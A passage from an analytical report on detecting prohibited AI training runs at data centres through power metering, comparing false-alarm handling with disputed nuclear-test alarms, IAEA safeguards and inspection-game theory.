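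Power-control loops seem less likely to cause false alarms at a large site than on a single card. On one A100, the loop produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. Kimpson and colleagues expect the loops of separate cards to be out of step, so that their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of cards. If each loop moved the power by 120 watts, the largest value in their model, 70,000 cards would produce a swing of about 32 kilowatts, while training on just 700 accelerators would produce a swing of about 210 kilowatts.

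Batch inference is the more realistic worry at the example site, because the operator's declaration already allows it. A group of servers that only processes prompts, or one that runs a large evaluation overnight, may repeat the same calculation and data transfer in step. Suppose a compliant site spends a tenth of its time on such work, and the tracker misclassifies it as training 97% of the time. The false-alarm rate per five-minute window would rise from 1% to about 11%.

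The verifier could keep a list of known harmless spectral lines for each site. Physicists who search for gravitational waves already do this, and discard any candidate signal that matches a line from their own instruments. But an operator who learned what was on the list might hide a training run at one of the listed frequencies. If the verifier ignored the frequency range of the power-control loop, the tracker would also miss signals in three of its 23 frequency steps, and fine-tuning runs in the simulations can have cadences in that range.

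### Grid disturbances and backup power

A disturbance on the grid changes the site's power much faster than a cooling failure does. The site may switch to batteries and then to generators within seconds or minutes, and a meter on the utility's cable shows a sudden fall. A test of the backup generators can look the same. Both are fairly easy to confirm, because the grid operator has its own record of a voltage sag and the site's operator can give notice of a test in advance. CyrusOne's *Data Centers* (2026) page, for instance, already includes a schedule of noise-related work at the company's Aurora campus, including work on the chillers.

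Faults on the operator's side of the grid connection are harder to confirm from outside. In Microsoft's West US failure, the utility was still supplying power when an on-site transformer broke down at 07:54 UTC. The generators started, but a control system failed to transfer the load to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Staff had 90% of the server racks running on generators by 09:31 and all of them by 11:29. The site did not return to utility power until 03:42 on 9 February.

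For about 40 hours, the whole site ran on generators, and a meter on the utility's cable would have recorded almost none of the electricity used for computing. In 40 hours the example site could complete 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the Scher draft's limit. The verifier should therefore put its meter on the building's side of the transfer switch, or meter the generators too.

### What each explanation predicts

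Each row of this table describes a single cause acting alone. The entries for network traffic are mostly inferred from how the equipment works, because the incident reports contain little information about traffic.

| Explanation | Power | Temperature | Network traffic | Maintenance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | One meter changes and its neighbour does not | Normal | Normal | Inspection of the meter finds a fault |
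| Cooling failure | Changes over minutes or hours, with no new cadence | Rises before the servers' power falls | Falls as servers slow down or stop | Urgent repairs, warnings to customers |
| Harmless periodic load | Regular cycle while the job runs | Normal for a busy site | Prompts and answers for batch inference; scientific code may look like training | Job logs, but no repairs |
| Grid disturbance or backup test | Falls and returns suddenly | Normal, unless the cooling fails to restart | Normal if the batteries last, otherwise stops | Grid operator's log, or notice of a test |
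| Prohibited training | Regular cycle for hours to months | Normal for a busy site | Heavy traffic between accelerators, in time with the power; little leaves the site | No matching entry, or a false one |

The order of events helps distinguish a cooling failure from a deliberate shutdown. In a cooling failure, the temperature rises before the servers' power falls. If staff turn the servers off, perhaps because inspectors are coming, the power falls first and the temperature falls with it. The heat calculation can also be used to check an operator's account, since it is close to impossible for chips to run at full speed for an hour after every pump has stopped.

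Scientific code and AI training are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both may involve many accelerators computing and exchanging data in step. Someone has to look at the code or rerun it to know which it is.

### How much a second alert adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine alerts. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If $T$ stands for prohibited training, $A$ for a cadence alert and $B$ for an alert from a second channel, then

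$$\frac{P(T \mid A,B)}{P(\text{not }T \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \text{not }T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,T)}{P(B \mid A,\text{not }T)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before any alert. The other two are likelihood ratios, each comparing how often an alert occurs with training and without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of prohibited training at the example site start at 1 to 1,000. The tracker's simulated detection rate of at least 96% and false-alarm rate of 1% give it a likelihood ratio of at least 96. One cadence alert therefore raises the odds to about 96 to 1,000, or a probability of about 9%. The alert is worth investigating, but an innocent cause is still much more likely.

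Next, a current probe on one of the suspected accelerators also raises an alert. If the two channels are independent, Kimpson's rates for the signature check (99.9% for disguised training, 0.6% for answer-writing) give a second likelihood ratio of about 167. The odds of training become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

In the formula, independence depends on how often the probe raises a false alert at compliant sites where the tracker has already raised one, rather than on how often it does so in general. The last fraction uses this narrower rate. If the tracker went off because somebody was running undeclared scientific code, the probe will almost certainly go off too, since the signature check responds to any undeclared work. The table shows what happens if some share of the tracker's false alerts has a cause that always triggers the probe as well.

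| Share of the tracker's false alerts that also trigger the probe | Likelihood ratio of the probe's alert | Probability of training after both alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent channels) | 167 | 94% |
| 1% | 63 | 86% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 48% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% |

If only one false alert in ten has a shared cause, the probability of training falls from near certainty to about 50%. Nobody has measured this share at a real site, and it seems to matter more than any improvement in either sensor. The example also assumes that the tracker's false-alarm rate is really 1%. At the site that spends a tenth of its time on batch inference, the tracker's likelihood ratio would be about 9, and a single alert from it would raise the probability of training to only about 1%.

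Data-centre engineers face this problem in their own backup systems. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* warns that spare chillers offer limited protection when they all depend on the same controls, pipes, power feeds or procedures. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that several redundant cooling systems failed at once at a Google data centre in London during the July 2022 heatwave. In Microsoft's West Europe region, a power sag took every cooling unit offline in November 2025, according to W.Media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage*.

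Alerts from the verifier's sensors can also share a cause. Two probes may use the same power supply, clock or software, or rely on the same flawed reference recording. If one pump fails, a power meter, a thermometer and a network tap may all show unusual readings, which a careless analyst could count as three separate reasons for suspicion. A second alert from the same meter five minutes later adds even less evidence, because the cause of the first may still be present.

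A report from a different kind of source, such as an employee who discloses a secret project, would be stronger evidence than another electrical reading. Most innocent causes of a suspicious reading would not mislead someone who knows what the computing job is. But the employee might have heard about the alert and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so even this evidence is not always independent.

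### A real cooling failure does not rule out training

A confirmed pump failure doesn't rule out a violation, because the cooling can fail while the operator is training a banned model. Confirming the failure lowers suspicion only as far as the failure explains the alert. A pump failure would explain a level alarm well, so the odds of banned training would return to about what they were before the alarm. After a cadence alarm, which a pump failure would not explain, the probability would stay near 9%.

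A hidden training run might even have caused the cooling failure. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, training jobs average roughly 90% of their peak power, compared with about 50% for inference jobs. Replacing inference with training across a site would produce far more heat, perhaps more than a cooling system sized for the declared work could remove.

Cooling failures are also often partial. In Sydney, staff shut down two halls, and equipment elsewhere could keep working. If half of the example site kept its cooling, the 35,000 accelerators there could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours while the other half was shut down for repairs. The Sydney incident lasted nearly 12 hours, and the one in Virginia more than 20.

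The failure may also damage the evidence. The heat in Sydney damaged some of the storage hardware, and turning off a server erases its working memory. An operator with something to hide would then have a true and well-documented reason for missing logs. Inspectors could check the repair on site, but they would also need to know what the accelerators were running before the pump failed and what those that still had cooling did afterwards.

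## Past treaty alarms whose cause was disputed

No AI treaty has produced an alert, so the best evidence on how states handle disputed alerts comes from nuclear testing. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans them underground, but it has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most states observe it anyway (Rombach, 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*).

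In the three cases below, the United States had a signal that looked like a secret test, and a natural event could have produced much the same signal. One case took less than three months to close. The other two are still open, one of them after 47 years.

### The Vela flash of 1979

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. On 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded such a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. No state has admitted to a test, though much of the suspicion has fallen on Israel.

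Nobody knew exactly where the flash had come from. A member of the panel that later investigated it explained, in notes held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive (2019), that analysts had inferred the region from the lack of other detections, since the source had to be somewhere only Vela 6911 could see. This also meant that there was no recording from a second satellite to compare.

In October 1979, a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA found that the signals a Vela satellite had recorded on 22 September were consistent with a nuclear explosion (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). A White House panel disagreed in mid-1980. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) traces the panel's doubts to the second pulse of light, when the strengths of the two sensors' signals did not match as expected. Two sensors pointed at the same distant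 explosion should give readings in a steady proportion, but debris close to the satellite could appear much brighter to one than to the other. The panel therefore thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Other officials rejected this explanation. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency cited underwater sound typical of a nuclear explosion at sea and called the White House panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's account of a 2019 conference that reunited many of the officials, reports that American agencies never agreed on a cause.

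Wright and De Geer made the strongest published case that the flash was a nuclear test. In 2017 they reanalysed the light signal using modern research on space dust and high-speed impacts. They found it consistent with a nuclear explosion and pointed out that the panel had offered no model of how a meteoroid could have produced it, according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*. De Geer and Wright (2018), in a second article titled *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, added evidence from underwater sound and from traces of radioactive iodine-131 in the thyroids of some Australian sheep, drawing partly on newly declassified papers and letters. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it could not have come from tests years earlier.

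Light, sound and radioactivity together are much stronger evidence of a nuclear test than the flash alone. But the same two researchers wrote both articles, and it is too late to collect fresh samples. Even they describe a low-yield test only as a plausible explanation.

### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. CIA analysts told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. The *Washington Times* reported the suspicion on 28 August. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) reported that Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said on the same day that it was an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea, 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya.

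The suspicion had some basis, because Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the islands' test site at around the same time, which made an unrelated tremor look like a violation. Russia said these were subcritical tests, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits them, and the United States was conducting similar ones in Nevada, according to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*.

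Locating the source more precisely largely resolved the dispute. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compression waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves). The gap between their arrival times grows with distance, so recordings from several stations can show where the waves started. Recordings from stations in northern Finland and on Spitsbergen placed the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres southeast of the test site. A classified US Air Force study put it about 130 kilometres from the site, according to Nilsen (1997).

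The relative strength of the seismic waves also pointed to an earthquake. Explosions push outwards in all directions and tend to produce strong P waves compared with their S waves, but the Kara Sea event's P waves were relatively weak. A small aftershock at the same place several hours later was also consistent with an earthquake. The analysis was harder because that day's data from ARCESS, a seismic station in northern Norway, were missing. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in *Nature*, explains that more distant stations could not record the high frequencies that distinguish small earthquakes from small explosions.

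According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada soon reached a strong consensus that the event was an earthquake. The US government took longer to reach that conclusion. In October, the *Washington Post* reported in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that some officials and scientists blamed the delay partly on distrust of Russia's activities near the site and partly on the CIA's reluctance to admit a mistake.

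On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel. The panel found that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at Novaya Zemlya, but would not say whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. The Arms Control Association thought this caution made the monitoring network look worse than it was. The finding was still enough to answer the treaty question, because a verifier only has to rule out the prohibited cause.

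### The Lop Nur allegation of 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the 1996 treaty. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock.

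The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, responded the same day. It said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question and that later analysis had not changed that finding, as quoted in Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna used the statement to rebut the accusation, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported.

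Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, released more details on 17 February. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The CTBTO (2026) then said its network had recorded two very small seismic events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the organisation could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

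The two CTBTO statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a station can record a signal too weak for anyone to recognise as a test. But readers could easily mistake the first statement for an all-clear. Osugi (2026) writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that it is unclear why the organisation took eleven days to mention the events.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found that the 2020 event produced strong P waves relative to S waves, which is consistent with an explosion. It warned that a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and said that it could neither confirm nor refute a test. Larger events are easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) showed that the waves from that magnitude 4.8 tremor, which occurred close to Lop Nur, resembled those of earlier earthquakes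 more than those of past tests. The waves from the 2020 event were roughly a hundred times smaller.

Estimates of the size of the suspected explosion depend on whether it was decoupled. NORSAR calculated an apparent yield of 3–15 tonnes, and the US State Department about 10. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt but would reduce it by a factor of only 20 to 40 in rock. If China set off a decoupled explosion in rock, a 10-tonne signal would mean a true yield of 200–400 tonnes. Rombach argues that a yield that large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are much smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if one assumes a decoupled explosion.

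Rombach also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's coordinates don't support this, since they put the two events about 60 kilometres apart. Osugi notes that both are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But NORSAR cautions that one station cannot fix the location precisely, so these distances do not rule out a test.

Attempts to find other evidence have been inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site or left no visible signs. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes a search of the network's recordings for weak signals that resembled known events in the region. Kitov's software found 30 small events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred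 at times of day that suggested mining or other industrial work, and none stood out as a test. An analyst still needs to review the events, but they show that a small signal in this region could have many innocent sources.

Nobody has announced finding radioactive traces, the direct evidence that Osugi considers missing. The United States may hold more evidence than it has released. According to UNITED24 Media, the *Washington Post* reported in March that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests. In August, Rombach still judged the public evidence inconclusive but thought Germany should take the allegation seriously.

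On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The experiment may help with future suspicious signals, but it has not settled the dispute over the 2020 signal.

### Why one case closed and two stayed open

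| | Vela, 1979 | Kara Sea, 1997 | Lop Nur, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Somewhere in the southern oceans | Offshore, about 130 km from the test site | Uncertain, with one good station |
| Other kinds of evidence | Underwater sound and iodine-131, both disputed | No underwater blast sounds | None made public |
| Inspection | None | None | None |
| Official finding | Mid-1980, still contested | After 80 days | No agreed finding |

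The strongest evidence clearing Russia was the tremor's location under the Kara Sea, where there was no sign that anyone had drilled or prepared a test. Location would be much weaker evidence for the operator of a data centre. The verifier knows which building its meter is attached to, but that building can hold both permitted and prohibited work. In that respect, an alert from the example site is more like a tremor directly beneath Novaya Zemlya while Russia was carrying out permitted experiments there.

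A different kind of sensor could have helped in the other two cases if it had produced clear evidence in time. Fallout collected within weeks of the Vela flash might have settled what caused it, whereas the readings from the two light sensors could be disputed indefinitely. Similarly, a verifier of AI training would do better to install a second type of sensor before the first alert than to look for one afterwards.

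Inspectors did not visit the suspected site in any of the three cases. The 1996 treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Voluntary visits have not replaced these inspections. According to Rombach, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and China and Russia declined.

The people judging these events also had their own interests. Varona accused the White House panel of bending to politics, and in 1997 the CIA had to assess its own mistake. The Lop Nur accusation came about three months after President Trump had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China called the accusation a pretext for American tests. A self-interested claim can still be true, as Russia's denial in 1997 was. Under the Scher draft's veto rules, either the accuser or the accused could block a finding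 in a similar dispute over an American or Chinese data centre.

### Where the comparison with data centres fails

The verifier can measure a training run again while it continues, whereas investigators of an explosion have only what their instruments recorded at the time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the whole example site would last five and a half months, or roughly 48,000 five-minute windows, so the verifier could replace a doubtful meter, add probes and still have most of the run left to observe.

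This advantage is much smaller at the lowest proposed threshold. A 10²⁴ FLOP run on the whole site would last only 48 windows. Even with 700 accelerators, the operator could finish four such runs in a row in the 80 days the Kara Sea inquiry took. A 10²⁷ FLOP run on the whole site would be about half done after 80 days.

Measuring again is little help if an innocent cause, such as batch inference, persists. A changed reading can also be ambiguous, because an operator who learns of an alert can stop training. The verifier would then see a normal signal and could not tell whether a harmless job had ended or someone had halted a prohibited run. By contrast, nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, and its radioactive debris is much harder to get rid of than a computer's logs.

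Verifiers of AI training would collect examples for comparison more easily than seismologists do. Seismologists depend on recordings of past tests, and the United States had to use chemical explosives in Nevada to learn more about decoupling. A verifier could record a legal training job, as Kimpson did to test his monitor, and could do so at the suspected site if the operator agreed.

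## How many alerts would be false and where to set the threshold

States argued over each of those three nuclear alarms for months or decades. A verifier with power meters at several hundred data centres might receive three alarms a week, even if every operator complied with the treaty.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window produces about 2.9 false alerts a day, or just over 1,000 a year, at one compliant site. The combined test that Kimpson and colleagues designed lowers the rate to 0.1% per day-long run. At 500 monitored sites, that would still produce about 180 false alerts a year (500 × 365 × 0.001).

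This count assumes that the verifier restarts the test every day. The verifier could in theory leave the test running and stay within the 0.1% limit, but the running product shrinks at a compliant site, typically to about 10⁻²⁴ after one day. If a training run began the next day, the product would have to build up from there, which would take about an hour and a half even if every window got the highest possible score. After a month of compliance it would take 39 hours, long enough for the example site to finish nine runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

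How much an alert means depends on how common violations are. If $\pi$ is the share of site-days that hide training, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alert is correct is

$$P(\text{training} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that one site-day in 10,000 hides training, and that the test detects 87% of hidden runs within a day, as it did in simulations against the best disguise. In 10,000 site-days, the verifier would get on average 0.87 correct alerts and ten false ones, so about 8% of alerts would be correct.

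At the 0.15% false-alarm rate measured in the simulations, the 8% would fall to 5.5%. That rate is based on only three false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.44%. At 500 sites, that range corresponds to between 90 and 800 false alerts a year.

| Share of site-days that hide training | Alert correct at 0.05% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.15% | At 0.44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
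| 1 in 100 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 8% | 5.5% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share of alerts that are real from 8% to 15%, whereas detecting every hidden run would raise it only to 9%.

The treaty's limit also affects these figures, because it determines how long a violation lasts. If the 500 sites together hid one run of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, lasting five and a half months, about one site-day in 1,100 would include hidden training, and about 44% of alerts would be correct. If they instead hid one four-hour run of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, less than 0.5% of alerts would be correct.

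### When false alarms share a cause

These figures apply if false alarms are independent accidents. Suppose instead that five of the 500 sites run a large batch evaluation every night, and it always sets off the test. Those five sites would produce 1,825 false alerts a year and the other 495 about 180, so the total would be 11 times what the verifier planned for.

Recurring false alarms would also make repeated alerts less useful as evidence. If false alarms were independent, the chance of a compliant site raising one on each of two given successive days would be one in a million. Across 500 sites, that would happen about once every five or six years, so a second alert on the following day would be very strong evidence of training. At the five sites with nightly evaluations, false alarms would occur every day, so a second alert would not be evidence of training.

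A shared cause can also trigger false alerts at many sites at once. If 100 sites installed the same update to their inference software and it changed the rhythm of their power draw, the verifier might receive 100 alerts in one morning. An inspectorate staffed for the average yearly number of alerts could not investigate them all in time.

Calibrating the test on each site's own record would remove many of the nightly false alerts. But it would also raise the threshold at those five sites, making them the best places to hide a training run.

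### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with alarms that are usually false. Its safeguards are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. When a facility measures its stock of material, the total rarely matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. The agency must then decide whether the difference is too large to be measurement error.

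Its glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022), describes the usual test. Analysts calculate the standard deviation of the difference that would result from measurement errors alone, and investigate if the actual difference is more than two or three times as large. An honest facility would fail the test about 4.6% of the time with the limit at two standard deviations and 0.3% with the limit at three. The agency chooses the false-alarm probability in advance, typically a small value such as 1%, to limit how many false anomalies it must investigate. The tracker's five-minute windows use the same 1%, but the tracker would run its test 288 times a day, while the IAEA runs its test when a facility closes its accounts.

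The glossary also separates random errors, which average out over repeated measurements, from systematic errors, which do not. A nightly batch evaluation behaves like a systematic error, so watching the site for longer does not average it out.

For detection, the IAEA commonly aims at a probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. It uses a simple formula to decide how many items inspectors should check:

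$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of items, $D$ is the number that a violator would have to falsify, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. If an operator had diverted 700 of the example site's 70,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to check 23 at random for a 20% chance of picking at least one diverted accelerator, 70 for a 50% chance and 230 for a 90% chance. The chance of detection would be lower if inspectors might fail to recognise a diverted accelerator. Choosing sites at random is much less efficient. If a violation is taking place at one of 500 sites, inspectors must visit 450 of them for a 90% chance of reaching it, so the verifier needs alerts to decide where to look.

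Inspectors also have to be quick enough. The IAEA bases its requirements for timely detection on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimates are 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A training run has no separate conversion step, so the comparable figure is the length of the run. At the example site, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about as long as converting low-enriched uranium. With 700 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 17 days, which is within the one to three weeks estimated for plutonium oxide. The same run on the whole site takes four hours, less than the conversion time for any nuclear material in the IAEA's table.

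The IAEA distinguishes between discrepancies, anomalies and non-compliance. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in a facility's records, which the operator may be able to explain. An anomaly is an unusual condition that *might* result from diversion or misuse, or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. Non-compliance is an actual violation of the agreement. By these definitions, a single unexamined alert seems closer to a discrepancy than to the anomaly that Kimpson compares it to. It would become an anomaly if nobody could explain it. An operator can also create an anomaly when responding to an alert, by refusing inspectors access they have a right to or by tampering with their equipment.

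### Choosing the threshold

A verifier can reduce false alerts by demanding more evidence, but then it detects training later or misses more of it. The right balance depends on whom each kind of error harms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false positives to miss fewer training runs, and a company renting out accelerators to prefer the opposite, because it would not want to accuse its customers falsely. Their classifier gives a probability of training, so either user can set its own threshold without retraining the classifier.

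Suppose that a missed run costs $M$ and that acting on a false alert costs $A$. If the probability of training is $p$, ignoring the alert has an expected cost of $pM$, and acting on it has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$. Acting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}$$

If an alert is right 8% of the time, responding to it is justified only if missing a real run would do at least 11.5 times as much harm as an unfounded response. That is easy to accept if the response is a phone call, but much harder if it is a public accusation against a nuclear power.

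The number of inspectors sets another limit. If the verifier can make 50 visits a year and receives 180 false alerts, it must explain nearly three-quarters of them without a visit. At the upper end of the confidence interval, with 800 false alerts, it would have to explain 94% without a visit.

It could also raise the threshold for the combined test's running product from 1,000 to 10,000, which would reduce false alerts to at most 18 a year if the windows at compliant sites are independent. An undisguised run would then set off the alarm after three windows with the highest possible score instead of two, a delay of only five minutes. The delay would be longer for disguised runs, because evidence of them builds up slowly.

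The threshold matters less when declared work and training look very different. Kimpson tried setting his monitor's threshold so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of the reference recordings would exceed it. At every setting, the monitor found all 188 hidden episodes and raised at most four false alarms while the accelerator was idle.

### When to use a limited number of visits

Inspectors can also visit without an alert, and the operator will try to guess when. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the mathematical study of this problem to arms control in the 1960s. In a version by Dresher, the violator cheats at most once and can count the inspector's visits.

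In the smallest case, the verifier can make one visit in two months. An operator who trains during the month of the visit always gets caught, which is worth +1 to the verifier. An undetected training run is worth −1, and compliance throughout is worth 0. Each outcome is worth the opposite amount to the operator. The table shows what each choice in the first month is worth to the verifier.

| | Operator complies in month 1 | Operator trains in month 1 |
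|---|---|---|
| Verifier visits in month 1 | −1 (operator trains safely in month 2) | +1 |
| Verifier saves the visit | 0 (the remaining visit deters training in month 2) | −1 |

The operator would train in the first month if the verifier always saved its visit, and would wait if the verifier always went early. Let $p$ be the probability of an early visit. The verifier can then expect $-p$ if the operator complies in the first month and $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$, if the operator trains. These are equal when $p$ is one-third, so neither choice gives the operator an advantage. The verifier's expected result is then −1/3. By the same reasoning, the operator should train in the first month with probability one-third. If both sides play this way, the operator trains undetected four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and complies throughout four times in nine.

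Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. With these payoffs, $n$ periods and $m$ visits, the violator's expected gain is

$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}}$$

Over 12 months, this gain falls from 0.85 with one visit to 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six, so a few surprise visits a year deter very little by themselves.

The verifier can do better by announcing the probability of a visit and using a random device, which both sides can check, to decide each month whether to visit. Von Stengel shows that the operator then complies as long as any visits remain, provided the verifier prefers compliance to catching a violation. In the two-month case, the chance of undetected training falls from four in nine to one in three, because the operator trains only if the verifier has used its one visit in the first month.

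The game has no sensors or false alarms. A working meter is a bit like an extra visit in every period, but only if the verifier follows up on the meter's alerts.

### A graded response

The verifier can start with private checks that impose little burden and move on to more burdensome, public ones only if the alert remains unexplained. The last column of this table uses the formula $A/(A+M)$, with the loss from a missed run set at 100 units and illustrative losses for each response.

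| Step | What happens | Cost if the alert is false | Minimum probability of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | Software looks for missing data, clock errors and meter faults, then scores the next windows | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Second sensor | Analysts compare a spare meter, a probe or a network tap | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Operator's explanation | The operator supplies job logs, maintenance records or a corrected declaration | 1 | 1% |
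| Technical visit | Inspectors test the meter and check a random sample of accelerators | 5 | 5% |
| Formal challenge | The verifier states its suspicion and requests a challenge inspection | 50 | 33% |

An alert that is right 8% of the time would justify every step up to a technical visit. A formal challenge would need further evidence that is about six times as likely if training is happening as if it is not. A second sensor could supply that evidence if few of its false alerts had the same causes as the meter's.

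The recheck is easier if the meter also reports on its own condition. The IAEA's remote equipment sends "state of health" data so that the agency can notice a fault or tampering early enough to respond. Analysts should also check the second sensor before they contact the operator, who might stop training once alerted.

A technical visit does not have to imply an accusation. The IAEA already makes visits to maintain equipment, find facts and discuss technical questions, as well as to inspect. If AI inspectors regularly came to service the meters, an extra visit after an alert would attract little attention.

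If the checks before a formal challenge took a week, the verifier could still interrupt a 17-day run on 700 accelerators, but a four-hour run on the whole site would have finished long before. At the lowest thresholds, the verifier would therefore have to skip some of these checks and accept more unfounded challenges.

### Whether to tolerate false alarms

False alarms can wear down trust on both sides. With 11 or 12 false alerts for every real one, analysts may get used to dismissing alerts. Compliant operators would have to keep explaining harmless events and receiving inspectors, and their governments might restrict access or leave the treaty. The Kara Sea earthquake shows how long an unfounded suspicion can last despite good evidence against it.

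Game theory gives another reason for caution. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) model one inspection at an unpredictable time, followed by a final check that always finds a violation. They assume that a false accusation harms both the inspectorate and the operator. A compliant operator can still be falsely accused, which makes compliance less attractive.

But ignoring alerts also weakens deterrence. If the verifier follows up only a quarter of them, chosen at random, an 87% detection rate effectively falls to 22%. An operator who works out which alerts the verifier ignores can lower the chance of detection further.

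Avenhaus and Krieger's model allows a rough comparison of these effects. With every cost measured in days of undetected violation, the operator complies if the penalty for a violation, $b$, is large enough:

$$b > t_0\,e^{-D} + f\,\frac{\alpha}{D}\left(1-e^{-D}\right)$$

Here $t_0$ is the time until the final check, $D$ is the inspection's chance of detecting a violation already under way, $\alpha$ is the chance of a false accusation, and $f$ is the operator's loss from one. Suppose the final check comes after 180 days and a false accusation harms the operator as much as 90 days of violation would benefit it. With 87% detection and 0.1% false accusations, the penalty must outweigh the gain from about 75 days of violation. Raising false accusations to 5% increases this only to 78 days, but cutting detection to 50% increases it to 109.

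In this model, a missed violation does much more harm than a false accusation. But the model covers only one inspection and leaves out the possibility that a state quits the treaty, which is probably what critics of frequent false alarms would fear most. Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectorates usually set $\alpha$ by convention, at 1% or 5%. Calculating the best value would require knowing what both sides stand to gain and lose, and nobody has done so in practice.

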